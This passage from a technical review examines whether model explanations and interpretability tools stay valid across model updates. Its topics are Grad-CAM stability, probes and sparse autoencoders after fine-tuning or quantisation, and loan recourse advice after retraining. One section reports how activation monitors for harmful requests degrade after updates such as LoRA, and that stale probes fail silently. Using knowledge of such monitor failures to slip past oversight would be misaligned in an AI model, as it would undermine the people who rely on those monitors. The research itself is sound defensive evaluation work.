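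Elangovan and Ting made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a grid separately, and Grad-CAM++ uses a more complicated average. The table shows how similar the earlier and later maps were. Overlap compares the regions where each map exceeds 20% of its maximum, and correlation compares the values across the whole map. Both are 1 for identical maps.

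| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last under both methods, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM also depends entirely on the tuberculosis class, which made up 4% of the test images but received 53% of the total weight when they corrected for uneven class sizes. In their direct comparison across images, the lead was 0.019, which they describe as negligible.

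Their main point holds despite this criticism, because InceptionV3's apparent stability depended heavily on the attribution method. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly differed between the two methods.

The choice of similarity measure mattered at least as much. ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap under both methods but also the highest correlation. The two measures can disagree because a map that shrinks around the same centre loses overlap even if its general pattern stays similar. Elangovan and Ting's conclusion that ResNet50V2's explanations were unstable under both methods therefore holds only for overlap.

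The objection is strong against ranking networks by the stability of their maps, but weaker against the claim that the maps changed at all, because every network's overlap was well below 1 under both methods. It is unclear how much of that change matters without a baseline, such as the overlap between two consecutive passes late in training. Both attribution methods also use gradients from the same layer, so they could share faults. Comparing them with occlusion would have been a more independent check.

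Elangovan and Ting ask whether such changes reflect the model or the method, but their experiment can't answer this. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the changes as a reorganisation of the networks' internal representations, which is plausible because fine-tuning changed the layers that produced the maps. But as in the cow example, signals can move inside a network while the classifier still relies on the same parts of the image.

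### Changing the suspected cue

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. Lee and colleagues measured this with the bias-flipped misclassification rate. They took the images that a network classified correctly, changed only the suspected cue in each, and calculated the fraction that the network then misclassified.

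They used it to test whether learning a new task could change what a network's old answers depended on. The first task was to classify small photographs, and colour gave no clue to the class. In the second task, colour was a strong clue, because up to 99% of the training images for half the classes were greyscale and a similar proportion for the other half were in colour. Other networks learned a version of the second task without this bias.

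Lee and colleagues switched images from the first task between colour and greyscale. This changed more of the correct answers in networks that had learned the biased second task than in those that had learned the unbiased version, so the difference can't simply be due to greyscale images being harder to recognise. The effect was largest with ordinary fine-tuning and smallest when they froze the network.

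The result was similar when networks learned to judge whether faces were young and the second task linked age with gender. But Lee and colleagues couldn't change only the gender of a face, so they compared accuracy for men and women instead. Uneven forgetting could also affect that comparison. In a third experiment, where the cue was a watermark, the bias in the second task did not affect the first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks' general tendency to choose recently learned classes may have hidden any effect.

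The colour experiment is better evidence of a change of reasons than any of the maps because it measures what the answers depend on. It shows that later training can make correct answers on an old task depend on a new cue. But the researchers compared networks trained on different second tasks rather than following individual images through an update, so the experiment doesn't show how many answers stayed right while their reasons changed.

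A test of that would use only images that both versions classify correctly. Suppose there are 100 such pictures of cows, and replacing the grass with a plain background makes the old version misclassify five and the new version 40. For at least 35 pictures, the model's answer would have stayed correct through the update but come to depend on the background. Replacing some other part of the picture in the same way would help show whether the new version is simply more sensitive to edited images.

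This kind of test requires a suspected cue, and maps can help find one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, but its accuracy fell to 82% on new images. The maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, and a retrained classifier reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement supports what the maps suggested, although the new training images may have helped in other ways.

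Removing one cue can still fail to reveal a change in a model's reasons. If an updated classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either the cow's shape or the grass, it will pass a test with the grass removed, because the shape is still there. Its new reliance on grass would show up only in pictures of grass without a cow.

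## Do tools for reading a model's internals still work after an update?

Researchers compute a new attribution map for each version of a model. They fit other tools to the internal activity of one version and often reuse them on later versions, which saves time and labelled data. Reuse is risky because an update can change what a pattern of activity means, while the tool still maps the pattern to its old meaning.

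### How the tools work

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property of an input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activity in one layer. A linear probe calculates

score = w · a + b

where a is the layer's activity. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and a few hundred are often enough. The probe responds only to the part of the activity that lies along w, so a change at right angles to w doesn't affect the score.

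A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many features. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder multiplies each of these values by a fixed vector and adds the results to rebuild the layer's activity. It is trained to do this as accurately as possible while keeping most features inactive. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it. Anyone who reuses a sparse autoencoder on an updated model therefore assumes that its features can still rebuild the layer's activity and that their old descriptions still fit.

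Researchers find a circuit, the group of components that work together on a task, by estimating how much each component contributes to the answers of one version of a model. Even without an update, circuits can vary from one input to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were largely the same across inputs, with a median reuse of 78.4% or 88.6% depending on the scoring method. For circuits made of individual neurons, the median was 3.9% or 4.5%. So if a neuron-level circuit looks different after an update, the difference may be no larger than the variation between two inputs.

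A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several versions of a model at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given input but a separate vector for each version, so comparing the vectors can show how an update changed the feature. Including a later version requires training a new crosscoder.

### Early evidence that tools carry over

In 2024, several groups found that fine-tuning mostly reuses what is already in the base (pretrained) model. Tsatsos (2026) summarises three of these studies in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Kissane and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the chat version. They replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. The base model's autoencoder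 preserved 98.85% of this ability, compared with 99.01% for one fitted to the chat version. For Gemma v1 2B, however, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly.

Prakash and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of which object has which attribute. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, but more strongly. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning made a small change on top of existing abilities instead of rebuilding them. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that a circuit's algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change.

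*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed circuits through fine-tuning on three mathematical tasks and found that the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. A list of the components in a circuit might therefore remain accurate after fine-tuning even if a description of how they pass information to one another does not.

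*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that the directions of features kept changing during pretraining even after the features had acquired recognisable meanings, and settled fully only late in training. A tool fitted to an early checkpoint is therefore more likely to fail after further training than one fitted to a finished base model.

### Probes that survive a rotation

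Tsatsos tested probes that detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each base model had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

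Tsatsos scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how far each update rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and how much the AUC changed when the Tsatsos probe was applied unchanged to the updated model.

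| Base model | AUC on base model | Reasoning model: rotation | Reasoning model: change in AUC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

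Geometry explains much of this. If the two groups of prompts form equal, round clouds and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ, an old probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles predict, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to w, where it cannot affect the score.

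A probe can raise many more false alarms after an update even if its AUC stays stable, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and not on the alarm threshold. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless prompts from another source that sounded dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

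The probes may also keep working after an update partly because they detect alarming wording, which the new model still has to represent. On the second set of prompts, their AUC was between 0.03 and 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text.

Probes can also keep working through much of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmarks. A probe fitted to the model Apertus-8B after 400,000 training steps had an AUC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, 2.2 million steps later, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted to the final checkpoint itself.

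### Where a probe looks, and how long training lasts

After an update, a probe may still work at one point in a prompt but fail at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with probes that detect information about a text's authorship, moving them between base and final models. Separation was defined as the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread within a group. Probes that examined activity at the words of the text lost at most 0.15 in separation, averaged over models. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes carried over only in part, and in one case hardly at all. The information about the text remained, but the model had reorganised the activity it uses to answer, much as in readout misalignment.

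Reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model's internal activity less than supervised fine-tuning does. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the main directions of activity before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning consistently rotated them by only a small amount. Tsatsos examined models trained by reinforcement learning alone but left them out of the main experiment. Their activity was almost identical to the base models', so they could not be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

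But small changes can add up. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 model as it learned to write code through reinforcement learning. The test prompts paired names with tasks, added distracting words, and then asked for the task paired with one name. A probe fitted before the training identified the right task 86.4% of the time at first and 71.4% at the end. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its accuracy fell only to 79.2%.

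Refitting therefore avoided about half of the loss. The other half might have occurred because the model encoded the pairs less clearly, although a different test in the same paper found no clear trend in a refitted probe. The experiment followed only one training run, so it shows that reinforcement learning can make a probe stale but not how often this happens.

### Supervised fine-tuning seen through a sparse autoencoder

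Fine-tuning can look almost harmless or very disruptive, depending on how its effects are measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each of three tasks and 50 for the fourth, which was calling software tools. Chopra then compared each model's activity before and after training, both directly and through a fixed sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features. The table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way.

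| Training task | Raw activity, layer 7 | Raw activity, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Both measurements can be right. Suppose three units have the activity (10, 1, 0) before an update and (10, 0, 1) after it. The cosine similarity is 0.99 because the first unit dominates, even though the other two have swapped values. Tsatsos notes that language models have a few units with very large values, which makes raw cosine similarity a poor guide. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before computing features, so it can detect changes that the large values hide. It can also exaggerate them,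 since a tiny shift can switch off a barely active feature.

Chopra measured how much the features' activity changed but not how well the features still rebuilt the model's activity, so these figures don't show whether the sparse autoencoder stopped working. A large change could mean that the autoencoder no longer fits the model, or that it still fits and has correctly detected a change in how the model works.

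By the similarity figures, safety training changed features far more in layer 22 than in layer 7, as with the other tasks. Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers, because the analysis listed 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts mean only that there were three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

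In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 817 mathematics problems and applied the same sparse autoencoder before and after. Of the 28,672 features, the 100 that changed most made up 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly damaged the model's performance on mathematics, while removing random features had little effect. This comparison is weak because many random features may hardly be active on mathematics problems.

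They could also identify many of the affected features in advance. Putting worked solutions in the original model's prompt changed 57 of the same top 100 features. Someone relying on particular features could use this method to predict which ones a planned fine-tune is likely to disturb. The method worked less well for reinforcement learning, which has no set of worked solutions to put in the prompt.

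Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume in their analysis that each feature still represents the same concept after fine-tuning, and they support this by citing earlier work instead of testing it. Later evidence suggests that the assumption is only partly safe. Tsatsos, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders from base models reconstructed chat models' activity 7% to 8% worse, and that features that remained relevant were active in different patterns.

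Tools fitted to a model's deep layers seem to be the most vulnerable to updates. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders fitted to the base version worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders fitted to that version, except in the deepest of the six layers tested.

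### Five generations of training on a model's own output

Most of these studies compare a model with one successor. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) followed two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, through five successive updates. In each generation, the model wrote about five million tokens and then trained only on them. A control copy of each model received the same amount of training on fresh human-written text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times the control's for Gemma.

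The researchers kept the original sparse autoencoders fixed and measured how well they rebuilt each new model's activity. To explain why a fixed tool should get worse, Gupte and colleagues analysed a simpler one, a linear autoencoder, which keeps the directions in which activity varies most and discards the rest. Its error is the variance in the discarded directions. They defined the staleness penalty as

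staleness penalty = error of the old autoencoder on the new activity − error of one refitted to it

Suppose activity in a layer with two units has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the autoencoder can keep only one direction. It keeps the direction with variance 4, so its error is 1. If an update rotates the pattern of activity by θ, a refitted autoencoder still has an error of 1, while the old one's error is cos²θ + 4 sin²θ. The penalty for keeping the old autoencoder is the difference, 3 sin²θ. For a 30° rotation, the penalty is 0.75, so the old autoencoder's error is 1.75 times that of a refitted one.

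The penalty for keeping an old autoencoder comes from movement in the important directions. A change in scale alone causes no penalty, because if the variance doubles in every direction, the old and refitted autoencoders both have twice the error. This may help explain why probes often outlast sparse autoencoders, since a probe needs only one direction to stay roughly in place, while an autoencoder has to capture all the main ones.

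In Pythia, the gap between the self-trained model and the control widened with each generation for sparse autoencoders of three sizes and three designs. The damage was greatest for the largest sparse autoencoder. In Gemma, the damage grew with depth, from slight in layer 5 to moderate in layer 12 to large and still growing in layer 19.

Gupte and colleagues then refitted the original sparse autoencoders to each new model. This removed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction, even in Gemma's layer 19. The new activity was therefore about as easy to break into features as the control's, but the old features no longer matched it.

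### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Refitting did not restore everything in Pythia. In 35 tests, Gupte and colleagues tried to identify properties of a text, such as its language or topic, from the features. With all the features available, the tests worked about as well on the self-trained model as on the control. With only the one, two or five most useful features, they worked less well on the self-trained model, and refitting didn't close the gap. The information was still there but less concentrated in single features.

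The linear autoencoder shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature, z₁, carries the information needed for a task, and another, z₂, carries something unrelated that varies equally strongly. A refitted autoencoder could replace them with

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new pair reconstructs the activity exactly as well as the old pair. Subtracting the second feature from the first and dividing by √2 recovers z₁, so a probe that uses both loses no information. But each new feature accounts for only half of the variation in z₁, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would find two mixed features where there used to be a clear one.

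Real sparse autoencoders also favour solutions with few active features, which rules out some of these mixtures. Gupte and colleagues therefore present the argument as showing only that information can spread out. In Gemma, refitting largely restored performance on the tests that used only a few features. Two other tests, which removed features and measured the effect, gave mixed results in both models.

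*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that sparse autoencoders fitted to fine-tuned models reconstructed activity much more accurately than those fitted to base models, but were far worse at detecting AI-written text.

The five-generation study is good evidence that representational drift can accumulate until a fixed tool no longer fits, but its training was unusual. Developers who train models on their own answers normally guide them with a reward or a demonstration and mix in other data. The study also had only one training run for each sequence of models, so the error bars reflect variation in refitting the sparse autoencoders, not in training the models. The damage scores subtract the control's results, so they exclude any staleness that ordinary training on real text also caused, which most users would want to know about.

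### Telling new features from old ones

Researchers fit a crosscoder to both versions of a model, so it is not out of date after the update, but it can misrepresent what the update changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined features that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A feature appears to be chat-only when its vector for the base model is nearly zero. Earlier researchers had interpreted these features as concepts that the model learned during chat training.

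Many of the features that seemed to be chat-only turned out to be in the base model too. Training a standard crosscoder adds a penalty for each feature, equal to its activity times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. If a concept has an activity of 1 and a vector of length 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 as well, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink a weak base vector to zero even though the concept is present in the base model.

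Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features suffered from one of these faults. A different design, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their vectors, largely avoided both, since splitting a concept uses two of the allowed features instead of one. The features identified as new with this design included ones for false information, personal questions and various reasons for refusing a request. A list of "new" features from the older kind of crosscoder is therefore likely to overstate how much an update changed.

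### Which updates leave a tool usable

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest comparison of updates. Duan fitted four probes to two chat models, one with two billion weights and one with seven billion. The probes detected harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted each probe at six depths and tested it, without refitting, after 12 kinds of update. In the table, a large drop is an AUC loss of at least 0.05, and a probe is unusable if its AUC is below 0.70.

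| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops (%) | Unusable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9 | 0 |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantised model) | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. It is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and in these tests it also kept the internal activity close enough to the original for the probes to work. LoRA is not meant to preserve outputs, and it often spoiled probes even though it trains relatively few values.

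Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, also aims to preserve its behaviour, but the effect on interpretability tools depends on the pruning method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing sparse autoencoders to a Gemma 3 model with half of its weights pruned. With a method called Wanda, the share of the activity's variance that the features did not reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4%. Simply removing the smallest weights raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

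How well a probe held up depended nearly as much on what it detects as on the update. Across all updates, Duan found large drops in 57% of the tests of probes for private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that should be refused. This helps explain why Tsatsos's results were more encouraging, since Tsatsos trained probes on the XSTest prompts, as Duan did for the most durable probe. Duan also read activity at the last token of the prompt, where *Represented but misread* found that probes carry over least well, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose the best layer for each model.

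Layer depth was less reliable for predicting how well probes would work after an update than for predicting how well sparse autoencoders would. LoRA weakened Duan's probes at most depths, and QLoRA harmed them most in the middle layers.

In most of Duan's cases, the information survived the update. New probes fitted to the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels, by running the same prompts through both versions and fitting a map from the new activity back to the old. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. For private information, it restored the AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair requires access to the old version.

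Such maps can even link models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used them to move probes from a small model to a larger one with similar accuracy. Sparse autoencoders did not transfer well without further training, but starting from a transferred one saved 30% to 50% of the computing needed to train a new one.

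On this evidence, a fitted tool usually remains usable after quantisation or careful pruning, and probably after brief reinforcement learning too. After supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA, a probe for a broad property may well still work, but a probe for specific information, such as private data, often won't. A sparse autoencoder can often still reconstruct activity in the early and middle layers after one round of fine-tuning, but the descriptions of its features need checking. The autoencoder is less dependable after repeated updates and in deep layers. There is less evidence on circuits, and it supports reusing a list of components more than an account of how they are connected.

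All of these tests used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is unknown how well the tools last in the largest commercial models. A stale probe still produces a score for every input, so its users find out that the scores have become unreliable only if they test it on examples whose answers they already know.

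## How can explanations be kept valid across model versions?

Some explanations go to people who may act on them months later. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that tells an applicant they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. If the applicant reaches £45,000 and applies again, but the lender has retrained its model in the meantime, the new version may still refuse the loan.

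### Why the advice is fragile

The lender's statement is a counterfactual explanation: it names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Usually it names the smallest such change. If a model M refuses an applicant x, the explanation is

the x′ closest to x for which M(x′) = "approve"

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different decision in future. Retraining doesn't affect the first two uses, which concern a decision that one version has already made. The third use, known as algorithmic recourse, treats the explanation as advice, which Wachter and colleagues described as based on the current model. However, a later version may judge the new application.

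Advice to make the smallest change leaves the applicant barely past the line for approval, so a slight shift in that line can make the advice wrong. Suppose the income threshold after retraining follows a bell curve centred on £45,000, with a standard deviation of £2,000.

| Income the lender advises | Rise the applicant needs | Chance that the new version approves |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | £15,000 | 50% |
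| £47,000 | £17,000 | 84% |
| £49,000 | £19,000 | 98% |

Another £4,000 makes approval almost certain, but the applicant has to earn it, and half the time £45,000 would have been enough.

### How often retraining invalidates advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained models on one set of data, generated advice on how people could get a favourable decision, retrained the models on a changed set and checked whether the advice still worked. Between 0% and 100% of it failed, depending on the data, the type of model and the method of generating advice. On German credit records, where the change corrected errors in the data, 4% of the advice from Wachter's method failed with logistic regression and 37% with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). On bail records from 1978 and 1980, 91% of the advice from the same method failed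 with a small neural network and 0.1% with a larger one. Both networks were about 99% accurate, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its advice will last.

Advice can fail even when the data hardly change. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained each network 100 times, changing only the random starting weights or removing a single training example. They tested three ways of finding a small change that would reverse a decision. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, new starting weights invalidated between 11% and 61% of the advice, and removing one example invalidated between 4% and 55%. On Taiwanese credit-card data, new starting weights invalidated between 24% and 78%.

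*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison, testing the same advice against eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled training data and a different network design. On HELOC, only 52% of the advice from Wachter's method remained valid, averaged over all eight. Yet none of the eight altered more than 5% of the models' predictions on ordinary test cases, averaged over four datasets. Advice fails more often than predictions change because minimal advice lies right beside the decision boundary, whereas ordinary cases lie at all distances from it. A lender that checked only how many decisions had changed would greatly underestimate how much of its advice had failed.

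### Advice that survives retraining

Several methods look for advice that is also likely to work on future versions of the model. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced the first, ROAR, which searches for a change that still works under the worst of a range of shifts in the model. The paper also proved that the extra effort required of the applicant is bounded. *ElliCE* (2026) instead requires the advice to work for every model in an approximation of the Rashomon set, the set of models about equally accurate on the same data.

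Moving further from the starting point is less reliable than the income example suggests. Rawal and colleagues argued that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail, which holds if the model has one straight decision boundary. A neural network can have several boundaries, so moving away from one may bring the applicant close to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of the recommended change explained at most 17% of the variation in how often advice failed.

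Their own method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. On HELOC, none of the resulting advice failed, but the required change was about 6 to 16 times as large as before. On the Taiwanese data, the change was about two to four times as large, and new starting weights still invalidated 4% to 11% of the advice.

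Kostrzewa and Zięba's results for HELOC suggest a smaller trade-off. Distance in the table is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical spread.

| Method | Advice still valid after a change (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 52.1 | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7 | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8 | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0 | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0 | 1.367 |

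APΔS tests its advice against small random changes to the weights. On HELOC, its advice was far more durable than that of Wachter's method and required smaller changes to the input, so Wachter's search evidently doesn't find the smallest change by this measure. But on breast cancer data, only 11% of APΔS's advice stayed valid under new starting weights, compared with 94% under small changes to the weights, which are all that its guarantee covers. RobX checks how stable the model's output is around a suggestion and, if necessary, moves the suggestion towards a past case that the model classifies favourably and stably. Its advice held up under every kind of model change on all four datasets, but on HELOC it required more than twice as much change to the input as Wachter's method did. The strict setting increased the change required without any visible benefit.

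Even RobX can fail when a model changes repeatedly. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) simulated streams of data whose underlying pattern gradually shifted while the model kept learning. After 2,000 new examples, between 29% and 100% of the RobX advice was still valid, depending on the stream and the model. Repairing the advice as the model changed, by moving each suggestion slightly towards recent favourable cases, kept at least 95% of it valid on average. The streams were artificial and had few features, so the figures may not carry over to real lending. Repair also means changing the advice while someone is following it, so an applicant who has just reached £45,000 may be told that the figure is now £47,000.

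### Sharing the burden with the lender

Robust advice may also be harder for some groups to follow than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that future models are most likely to approve people who resemble many past successes. Where one group supplies most of the data, robust advice therefore pushes everyone towards that group's typical behaviour. In hiring, it might favour a formal degree over self-taught skills. In most of the 36 datasets they tested, settings that produced more durable advice also produced larger gaps between groups in the effort needed to follow it, weighted by how often each group was refused. These are correlations across different methods and settings, so they don't show that durability alone caused the gaps.

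Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the burden. Developers often train several models before choosing one, and could choose the model that honours the most past advice from among those that are about equally accurate. If a random model honours a piece of advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 99.9%. But the formula covers only one applicant, and the lender has to use the same model for everyone. If 20 applicants each had an independent 50% chance, the probability that at least one of the ten models would keep the advice valid for all of them is about 1 in 100,000. In practice, the applicants' chances are not independent. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models raised the share of advice that stayed valid, mostly where that share had been moderate, but some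 advice still failed.

For a stated period, a lender could also judge returning applicants using the model version on which their advice was based. This would guarantee that the advice stayed valid, but the lender would carry the risk that the old version was wrong.

Either policy requires the lender to store its advice. Stored counterfactual explanations are easy to retest because each one predicts a specific decision. Before releasing a new version, the lender can run every stored suggestion through it and count the approvals. Attributions take more work to check after an update because they don't predict a specific decision.

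### Re-explaining a fixed set of inputs

One approach is to keep a fixed set of test inputs and explain them again after each round of training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, did this with two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, during fine-tuning. The models learned to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether a sentence answered a question. After each of five passes through the training data, Dhayalkar calculated how much each word or part of a word contributed to the model's answer on the same 500 examples. The attributions for each example were made positive and scaled to add up to 1. Explanation drift was then

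drift = 1 − rank correlation between the new and previous attributions

averaged over the examples. It is 0 if the words keep the same order of importance and 1 if the two orders are unrelated.

Drift fell early in training. Dhayalkar defined a stabilisation point as the earliest pass at which the average of two successive drift scores is no higher than the median for the run, and found it at the third pass in every run. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because with five passes the rule selects the third whenever drift falls steadily, however large the drift still is. For example, if the four drift scores between passes are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the median is 0.15, which is also the average of the second and third scores. A developer comparing released versions would need a threshold from outside the run, such as the drift across an earlier update that proved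 harmless.

Dhayalkar also tested whether attributions could reveal a shortcut, by adding to about 80% of the training examples an artificial word that hinted at the right answer. The share of attribution on this word peaked near the third training pass, while accuracy on normal examples stayed fairly high. At that point, DistilBERT scored 83.5% on the question task, compared with 88.1% without the shortcut, and a developer with no clean model for comparison could easily miss the loss. The drift score didn't expose the shortcut, since the stabilisation point was the same with and without it. Dhayalkar detected it by measuring attribution on the word, which was already under suspicion, in a separate set of 200 examples containing it. A fixed test set would miss this kind of shortcut if none of its inputs contained the word.

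The score misses other changes too. If three words' shares move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, their order is unchanged and drift is zero, although the model now relies almost entirely on one word. Making the attributions positive hides when a word switches from supporting an answer to opposing it. Because each comparison is with the previous pass, many small changes can add up unnoticed. Comparing each version with the one originally explained would detect this accumulated change.

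### Explaining the difference between versions

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, directly explain what an update changed. For each input, they subtract the old version's attributions from the new version's:

Δφ = φ_new − φ_old

They calculate each attribution by replacing one feature with a typical value from the training data and recording how far the model's score falls. Both versions use the same typical values and the same class. Three of their measures are:

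- **Magnitude**: the sum of the changes in attribution, ignoring their signs.
- **Conservation error**: the gap between the sum of the changes, with their signs, and the change in the model's score.
- **Coupling**: the correlation, across inputs, between magnitude and the size of the change in the score.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why a developer needs more than one of these measures. Its update left the answer for (0.8, −0.6) at 0.8 but changed the contributions from 0.8 and 0 to 0.512 and 0.288. With zero as the typical value, the differences are −0.288 and +0.288. The conservation error is zero because these differences add up to zero and the answer did not change. The magnitude is 0.576, which shows that the reasons for the answer changed.

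Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models, covering five older types of classifier and three small datasets. When they changed one classifier's kind of boundary on breast cancer data, coupling was 0.998, so the inputs whose attributions changed most also had the largest changes in score.

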